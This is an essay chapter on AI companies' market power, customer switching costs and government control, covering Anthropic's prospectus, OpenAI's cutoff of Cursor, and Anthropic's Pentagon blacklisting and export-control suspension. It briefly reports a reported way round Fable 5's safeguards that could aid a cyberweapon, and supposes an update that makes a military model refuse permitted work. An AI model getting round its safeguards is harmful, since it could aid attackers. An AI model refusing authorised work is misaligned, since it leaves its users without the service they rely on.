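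Prices are harder to interpret, because a task can cost more even when each token costs less. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. These are prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens because they reason at length before answering. If the price of a million tokens falls from $10 to $2 while the number of tokens a task uses rises from 50,000 to 400,000, the price of the task rises from 50 cents to 80 cents.

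Anthropic says its own prices per task are also falling. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports the company's claims that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical work. These are the seller's own figures and compare its new models only with its old ones. A customer deciding whether to leave would also need to know what a rival charges for the same finished work.

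Much of the recent evidence about customers comes from the same document, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that paid by usage. Many contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit for several years, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

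Some customers may already have moved their work to rivals. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by 45 per cent in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when the company's models had become less useful relative to others, and notes that OpenAI's Astra had impressed people. That would fit with customers being able to switch easily. But 45 per cent in three months is still very fast growth, and Mowshowitz also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

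Anthropic's margins are less reassuring. If customers could switch to an equally good service at no cost, competition should push prices down towards the cost of serving them. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after that cost in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and fees to partners, it puts the 2026 figure at 66 cents.

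This margin is weaker evidence of market power than it looks. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its compute, and when a seller cannot serve everyone who would pay, its price rises even if no customer is locked in. The margin also has to pay for research, and the company still made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. If such margins lasted after compute became plentiful and research costs stopped growing, they would be much better evidence that customers find it hard to leave.

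A shortage of compute also weakens the customer's bargaining position. The company that lost $850,000 a year when the hospital left would lose almost nothing if another buyer were waiting for the same chips.

Leaving an AI supplier can be difficult even when the contract allows it. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47 per cent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Zapier sells tools for connecting different companies' software, so it benefits if executives worry about relying on one supplier. The question was also about an overnight shutdown, so the answers are little evidence of how disruptive a move planned over several months would be.

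Customers seem to cope much better with losing a model if they have prepared for it. In the summer of 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing any model hardly noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. His account is an impression, but it fits the formula, since a team that has already tested a second model has little switching cost left.

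### Cursor loses its supplier, then gets it back

In August 2026, OpenAI moved to cut off Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose which company's AI model to use. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion.

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract on 12 November and would supply no new models to Cursor in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it had given the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

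OpenAI also sells a coding agent, Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a means of competing. OpenAI's stated reason may have been sincere, but a company that wanted to weaken a rival could have made the same announcement.

Cursor's immediate dependence on OpenAI seems to have been small. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding compute for its Claude models in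 Cursor.

Truell had reason to play down the loss, and an average of 5 per cent probably understates it. Programmers who had chosen OpenAI's models presumably preferred them. Cursor had also attracted its customers partly by offering every leading model, so losing one supplier made the tool less attractive even to people who seldom used that supplier's models. The refusal to provide new models also meant that the loss would grow as the old ones fell behind.

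Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed three options for programmers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor. They could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account, though this would not work with autocomplete, automations or agents running in the cloud. They could install OpenAI's own coding extension inside Cursor, or they could switch to another company's model and change nothing else. Programmers who did not mind which model they used could therefore keep working in Cursor, while those who relied on OpenAI's models in an automated process might have had to rebuild it.

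The shutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, and gives more developers and businesses access to Astra. It also includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

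OpenAI may therefore have gained something by threatening to leave, but outsiders cannot tell how much, because neither company disclosed the financial terms and the protections remain vague. Clubic relays several guesses by the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling its own shares, while SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product it had just paid $60 billion for and to rent data centres to OpenAI. No one has confirmed these guesses, but in each of them one company needed something from the other.

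The outcome supports the view that competition restrains suppliers, at least when the customer is large. SpaceX could offer a popular product, other companies' models and scarce compute. A start-up with ten employees and nothing to offer would have had only the eleven weeks, or less, depending on its contract. OpenAI would probably have had no reason to cut off such a start-up until the start-up began to compete with an OpenAI product, when losing the model would have hurt it most.

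### Agents are harder to leave than models

Von Thun worries most about AI agents, which can buy things, send emails and make bookings. An agent that has learned a person's preferences and works through her bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to replace than a chatbot. He thinks developers will try to keep customers this way because they can't keep them through better models alone.

In the formula, the cost of switching can grow even if every rival's agent remains exactly as good as the user's own. Suppose each year of use adds $50 worth of preferences, permissions and records that a user cannot take with her. After one year, a user who plans a year ahead will accept terms up to $50 worse than a rival's to avoid starting again. After six years, she will accept terms up to $300 worse.

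Competition for new users could return some of this money in advance. In *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995), the economist Paul Klemperer described markets in which firms offer bargains to attract customers, then charge them more once it is hard for them to leave. If an agent's owner expects to take an extra $300 from a user later, it may give her months of free service now. The total she pays over her lifetime can then be fair, but the free months do little to protect her from changes she did not foresee, such as the agent starting to favour shops that pay its owner.

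That sort of term would be especially hard to detect. Von Thun points out that users cannot tell whether an agent acts for them or for the company that owns it. A shopper who pays 3 per cent too much on every purchase may never notice, because she bought the agent to avoid comparing prices herself. If she does not notice the loss, it will not prompt her to leave, even if leaving would be easy.

Large platforms have a further advantage because they control other widely used products. Google bundles its Gemini agent with Search and Android, Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office, and Meta bundles Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram. Von Thun says that such companies also restrict rivals' access to these platforms. If a rival's agent could not read a user's messages, a better model would not make up for the missing access.

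Much of this is still a prediction. Von Thun concedes that the market for agents remains competitive and that many of the harms he describes are only beginning to appear. He doesn't report how many users have tried to leave an agent and given up. People may also keep two agents, as many keep two email addresses, or companies may attract users by importing their settings from a rival. His argument is strongest where one company controls both the agent and the accounts it needs, because that company can decide whether the import works.

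### What a rival has to buy

Customers who leave one developer need another to go to, and frontier models have become very expensive to develop. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use, and $2.38 billion to serving paying customers. To match that half-year figure of $5.93 billion, a rival would need to spend about $12 billion a year before serving any customers. This is much more than the $1 billion training run that Goldstein and Salib used in arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly.

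The cost is also rising. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered, while its revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Anthropic would not have made these commitments unless it expected the market to grow very fast, which suggests Sutton was right that companies spend more in advance as a market grows.

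A follower can save some of this by imitating the leader. Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained its models partly on the answers of OpenAI's models, a method called distillation. It lets a follower learn from the leader's results without repeating all the research behind them. But the follower needs access to the leader's model, and OpenAI's terms forbid the practice. The leaders therefore have a reason to sell to everyone except the companies most able to replace them. The stronger protections in the Cursor agreement cover the outputs of OpenAI's models, so they may serve partly to prevent distillation.

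Rivals also have to find chips and data centres, and several of the companies that own these sell their own models. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and from May 2026 it agreed a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that its three main cloud suppliers might put their own needs first and might learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, sells the rival Grok models and offers Claude to programmers in the former Cursor.

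Vipra and Korinek predicted much of this in *AI monopolies*, published in Economic Policy. They expected AI developers to face growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. SpaceX now has data centres, models and a coding tool. A new developer with none of these would have to buy at least data-centre capacity from a competitor.

Anthropic has spent a good deal to avoid depending too heavily on any single supplier. It built software that moves work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which it says took years of significant investment. It has also begun leasing dedicated data centres through other partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. These measures make it easier to leave a supplier if it ever has to, but only where there is an alternative. The software cannot make up for chips that are never manufactured,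 and Financial Express (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that any restriction on advanced chips from Taiwan, particularly from the manufacturer TSMC, would hurt its business.

### What Anthropic needs from its customers and suppliers

The same prospectus shows how much a leading developer depends on its customers. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25 per cent of its revenue in the nine months to September 2026, though none accounted for more than 10 per cent. Revenue over those months was roughly $33 billion, so the five paid an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. Anthropic would concede a lot to keep a customer of that size.

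The customers below them have much less bargaining power. Anthropic had about 250 customers worth at least $10 million a year and more than 1,900 worth at least $1 million. If the hospital spent $1 million a year with Anthropic, it would be among roughly the top 2,000 customers, yet its departure would cost the company only about 0.002% of its revenue at the second quarter's pace. The hospital could lose its scheduling system over a dispute that no senior person at the supplier knew about.

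Customers as a group matter far more, because Anthropic has committed to paying for compute whether or not customers buy its services. Estimates of these commitments differ, partly because Anthropic redacted its own total (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026). Forlini puts the total at $542–567 billion, while Muppidi and Hirsch put it at up to $807 billion (*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026).

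Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. One of the SpaceX contracts allows cancellation from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80 per cent of that regardless of use, according to an earlier Reuters report cited by IBTimes UK and based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The company had about $132 billion in cash and similar investments in June, which would cover a bad year but not a lasting fall in demand.

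Anthropic therefore can't risk driving away large numbers of customers, which protects customers against terms that most of them would refuse. A customer with an unusual complaint would have this protection only if customers organised, for instance if several hundred hospitals negotiated one contract.

The suppliers depend on Anthropic as well. By the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that other companies own the buildings and machines, and that Anthropic's promise to pay lets them finance the construction. If Anthropic failed, those companies would be left with the data centres and the debts. Amazon or Google might then rent the space to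 someone else or use it themselves, but a smaller builder that had borrowed against this one tenant's payments might not survive.

Many of Anthropic's customers also buy its models through cloud companies, whose marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. A business that buys Claude through Amazon can often try another developer's model under the same contract, which makes it easier to leave Anthropic. But its bills, data and security settings stay with Amazon, which it may find much harder to leave. Easy switching between models can therefore strengthen the cloud company that sells them.

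### Who can leave, and at what cost

Large firms can leave a developer if they prepare for it. Suppose the hospital paid $50,000 a year to keep a second service tested and ready, and this cut its switching cost from $600,000 to $60,000. That would reduce the burden of bad terms it might have to accept by $180,000 a year, more than three times the cost of the precaution. A small clinic might have to pay nearly as much for the same tests with far less at risk, so it could sensibly decide against them. For businesses that have built one company's agents into many of their processes, the tests will be more expensive and less conclusive.

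Someone who uses a chatbot for occasional questions can easily replace it in minutes. An agent gets harder to replace as the user connects more things to it. She has no one to negotiate the terms with, and for the most part she can refuse only the terms she can see.

Rival developers are in a weaker position than customers. A company with modest aims may do well by building on open-weight models and renting chips, but one that wants to compete at the frontier needs billions of dollars a year and several suppliers, some of which will also be its competitors. SpaceX could bargain over Cursor because it already had money, models and data centres, so a new entrant can learn little from its success.

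Poorer countries can download the same open-weight models as anyone else, but many have nowhere to run the large ones. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, found that the big cloud companies keep their AI chips in only about thirty countries. A health ministry elsewhere could leave an American developer by renting foreign servers to run an open-weight model, but it would then depend on the servers' owner and on the government of the country where they are located. The American order of 2026, which was aimed at foreign nationals, shows that this is a practical risk. The ministry could avoid it by running a small model on its own machines, which nobody abroad could switch off, but it would lose whatever the larger models do better.

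## Can governments still command the companies?

### Power on loan

The order that led Anthropic to switch off its top models in 2026 points to a common reply to worries about private owners, which is that companies get all their power from the law and governments can take it back. A company exists because a state registers it. It can keep its models to itself because courts would punish anyone who stole them, and it can sell them only where governments let it. Hale and Cohen would accept this, since they traced an owner's power to property law. But a government with the legal right to take back a company's power may still find it hard to do so.

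A legislature nearly always has the legal right to tax a company, change the terms it operates under, or close it. Its ability to do so in practice depends on whether officials know what the company is doing and how long they can manage without its services. At least one company became the government of a large territory, and its home state took almost a century to end its rule.

### The company that ruled Bengal

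Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave its London merchants a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for fifteen years. Later charters added the rights to keep soldiers, mint coins, hold courts and make war on non-Christian rulers. At this stage the Company still depended on the Crown for its power, because the Crown could refuse to renew the charter.

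The Company then acquired power that London had not granted it. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with the help of Indian bankers and a general who had agreed to betray him. In August 1765, after another Company victory, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa (the *diwani*) in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company could now pay its army out of taxes and use the army to collect them. It also largely stopped sending silver from England to buy Bengal's cloth, because it could use Bengal's own taxes instead.

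Drought and famine followed in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor in Bengal, wrote to its directors in 1772 that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. A business that lost a third of its customers would normally lose much of its income, but the Company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768.

Parliament was slow to control the East India Company, partly because the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year from 1767 and many members of Parliament owned its shares. Ministers gained real leverage only when the Company ran short of money in 1772. They lent it £1.4 million, and the Regulating Act of 1773 placed its Indian territories under a governor-general and council. An act of 1784 made its political decisions subject to a board of ministers. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833, which left it governing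 India as a contractor for Britain. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown.

Edmund Burke, who led the impeachment of Hastings, called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it was one almost from the start, because it governed the people of its early settlements long before Plassey. In 1858, 93 years after the grant of the *diwani*, the British state took back the power it had lent the Company. The people of Bengal gained much less from this than the state did, because the Crown's officials answered to London just as the directors had.

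AI companies lack nearly everything that let the East India Company rule. William Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy* (2019), puts its army at about 200,000 men in 1803, twice the size of Britain's. It taxed people who could not refuse, and it operated so far from London that a reply to a letter could take a year. An AI company has to earn its money from customers, and police can reach its offices and data centres within an hour.

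In both cases, the government is weaker because it relies on companies for information. Ministers in the 1770s learned about Bengal largely from the Company's own papers and employees, and officials today learn about a new model largely from its developer or from another company that has tested it.

### Where Starlink worked in Ukraine

A company can affect a war if an army relies on its service. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Elon Musk's SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet in Ukraine at a minister's request. Ukrainian troops soon used it to fly drones and direct artillery.

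Elon Musk refused an urgent request to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. He confirmed the refusal and said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first stated that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there, but Isaacson then corrected this, as Starlink had not been working in the area.

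Reuters reported a more serious episode in July 2025, in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia*. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had coverage cut in late September 2022 in areas including parts of the Kherson region. Ukrainian troops lost their communications, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The shutdown is less certain than the well-established refusal near Crimea because the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

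Musk's refusal alone is enough to show power over others, because it changed what the Ukrainian navy could do that night and no comparable service was available. One can think he decided well, since he feared the attack might provoke a nuclear response, and still object that one man with no public office made the decision.

The American government could have taken away much of Musk's power over Starlink in Ukraine, and to some extent it did. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX that put part of the Ukrainian service under agreed terms. But Ukraine still depended on a service that others controlled. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Kyiv for a deal on minerals. Musk called the report false. If it was true, command over the company had given Washington the same power that had worried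 people when Musk held it, and Ukrainians could not vote either the negotiators or Musk out.

### Two uses the Pentagon could not have

Anthropic has come into dispute with its own government over the Pentagon's use of its model, Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of how the dispute began. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 officials insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

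Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was at stake. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions, but said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also argued that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

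On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created this label to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration. No American company had publicly received it before (*Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic*, Reuters report in Newsmax, 2026). President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026).

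Formal notice followed on 4 March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's complaint that the department also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That requirement was odd if Claude was dangerous enough to ban at once, but it suggests that the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

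Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. They have gone in opposite directions.

| | Narrower statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Broader statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| What the label affects | Pentagon contracts for military information systems | Pentagon procurement, and possibly civilian agencies after a review |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
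| Interim ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the label | 8 April: judges leave the label in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In March the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated against Anthropic for its views. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" behind the label. She also blocked Trump's order to the other agencies.

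The appeals judges in Washington weighed the two sides' possible losses differently. If they left the label in force, one private company might lose money. If they suspended it, they would be managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war with Iran. They did accept that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and they sped up the case. Meanwhile, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies could still buy it.

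Lin's final ruling on 27 August was harsher than her first. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and that they had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. One of her reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, was that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after labelling it a danger.

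After the court ruling, Pentagon Undersecretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. The designation under the broader statute remained in force and Judge Lin had no authority over it, so the announcement did not defy the court.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the contract allowed (quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The statute covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so a supplier's motives made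 no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute covered a contractor that openly enforces its declared restrictions.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor. This objection has some force. On the majority's reading, a company whose drones refuse to fly near civilian airports might also be a supply-chain risk, because it controls how its product operates. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

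### Dictating to a government or disagreeing with it

The administration's supporters see a private company trying to make military policy. When the appeals court refused to suspend the label in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". Neither voters nor Congress chose Amodei, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid autonomous weapons.

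Their argument is stronger for AI than for most weapons, because a developer can retrain a model after the army has come to rely on it, whereas a rifle works the same way whatever its maker thinks of the war. Justice Department lawyers argued in July that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would inspect hardware. Suppose a unit uses Claude to sort radar contacts, and an update makes the model refuse whenever human supervision appears inadequate. The unit could lose its radar picture during an attack even if nobody at Anthropic meant it any harm.

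Anthropic's supporters answer that the company did not stop the government from doing anything. It declined to supply its own product for two purposes, and officials could buy from someone else, as they did that same day. Friedman thought this freedom to refuse protects sellers as well as buyers. Anthropic's supporters argue that the government went beyond an ordinary commercial disagreement when it used a law against saboteurs to punish a critic.

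How much power a company gains over a government by refusing to sell depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere. Because OpenAI was ready to sign, Anthropic's two conditions caused the Pentagon some delay and inconvenience. If Anthropic had been the only company with a usable model, it could have used the same conditions to decide which weapons the United States could have, and Blanche's complaint would have been much more serious. It is hard to say that the company was dictating anything in February 2026.

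The government's intent to punish Anthropic is less clear than Lin's ruling suggests. Cancelling the contract would not have removed Claude from military systems, because other contractors could still have built it into theirs, so the ban on subcontracting may have had a security purpose. But that purpose cannot explain Trump's order to every civilian agency, since uses such as sorting a tax office's mail put no soldiers at risk. The administration's public remarks calling Anthropic arrogant also make it hard to believe that it cared only about reliability. On balance, the government probably punished Anthropic for its opinions, although it also had a real concern about depending on a model that someone else controls.

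Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon's business, which it claims has cost it billions of dollars. The Pentagon obtained AI from OpenAI but has not made Anthropic supply Claude on its terms. Anthropic's total revenue still kept growing fast. It had so many other customers that it could afford to lose even a very large one, so it was free to resist in a way that a company making only missiles would not have been.

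### The letter that switched off Fable 5

The government proved much better at stopping Anthropic than at making it cooperate. On 12 June 2026, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, which it had released to the public only days before, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the company withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. Rozenshtein notes that nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

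The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow trick, which mostly consisted of asking the model to read and repair some code. It said the trick had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

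NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) relays CNN's report that the trusted partner was Amazon. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it, and may simply have done its duty by reporting a danger. Still, officials who cannot judge a model without help have to rely on people who can, and those people often work for a competitor. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, complained that the government had reviewed a model before its launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

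The department's legal authority was uncertain too. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never sent one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the department cited in the letter. One concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, so it hardly covers ordinary users in countries such as Denmark. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

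Even if Fable 5 falls under that second provision, answering a foreigner's question probably does not export anything. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights, and the department's 2016 guidance does not count merely potential access to a technology as a release. The government could reply that foreigners might copy the model by distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can often work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did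 not cover it.

These doubts made little practical difference. Anthropic disputed the finding but obeyed that evening, and its executives spent the next two weeks negotiating. The department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side disclosed what technical changes it had made. During the same weeks, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved.

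No statute requires companies to get the government's permission to release a frontier model, so Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* overstated the law when it concluded that they now need it. But OpenAI behaved much as if such a statute existed. A government that can withdraw a model on a Friday evening, when hundreds of millions of people use it, has power over its developer. It has the same power over the developer's customers, who had no part in the dispute.

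The remaining restraint on this power is that foreign customers can leave. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, recalls that strict limits on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged other countries to develop their own. Every surprise shutdown gives foreign customers, such as hospitals, another reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. Later orders will be less effective than the first because customers who expect them will prepare.

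### Powers in Brussels and promises in Washington

The European Union has tried to set out its powers in advance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risks, which its developer must assess and reduce. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

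For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. Anthropic spent several times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a company competing for customers might decide to pay the fine. Being forced to withdraw from a market of some 450 million people would be a far greater threat, though it would also hurt European firms that had built the model into their work. The Commission's power over a developer therefore depends partly on how easily Europeans could do without that developer's products.

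The European procedure has clear advantages over the letter of 12 June. A published law sets out the grounds, the developer can respond before the Commission fines it, and a court can overturn the fine. But the procedure is slower, which would matter if a model were already helping someone attack a power station. The Commission can close the European market to a dangerous model, but it cannot stop a company from training or using the model in Texas.

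American officials have relied more on inquiry and persuasion. On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so the government could depend less on what developers choose to disclose. But the general law against unfair or deceptive practices rarely lets the FTC fine a company for a first offence. It usually has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties only if the company violates the order, so the investigation might not change any company's conduct for years.

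On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*, the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law, and Pettit would not count it as an outside check.

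The accord may nonetheless be harder to abandon than its wording suggests. Anthropic signed it four days after the appeals court upheld its blacklisting, and three months after the Commerce Department switched off its best model. A company in that position has good reason to keep a promise it made to the president. But that reason is fear of what officials might do, and they could use the same fear to make the company do things the accord never mentioned.

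### When company and state stop checking each other

In February, Anthropic refused a government demand and survived the penalties because it had other customers and a judge who would hear its case. In June, it obeyed a government order. People outside both organisations can benefit from either result, because the government's power to stop a company protects them from reckless owners, and a company's ability to refuse may also protect them from reckless officials.

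If governments and companies combine, people lose the protection each can offer against the other. The East India Company came closest to this when it paid the Treasury £400,000 a year and had shareholders in Parliament. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter, and Parliament had grown used to the Company's money, so neither had much reason to investigate what was happening in Bengal.

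Suppose the law forbids the police to compile files on citizens without a warrant, but a company's terms of service allow it to analyse its users' messages. The police buy the analysis, and the company gets a large contract and friendly treatment from regulators. If anyone complains, the police say a private firm did the work, and the firm says its users agreed. This is why Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance mattered to people who would never use Claude. If every supplier had accepted "all lawful uses", only the law would have limited officials, and they would often have interpreted it themselves, in secret.

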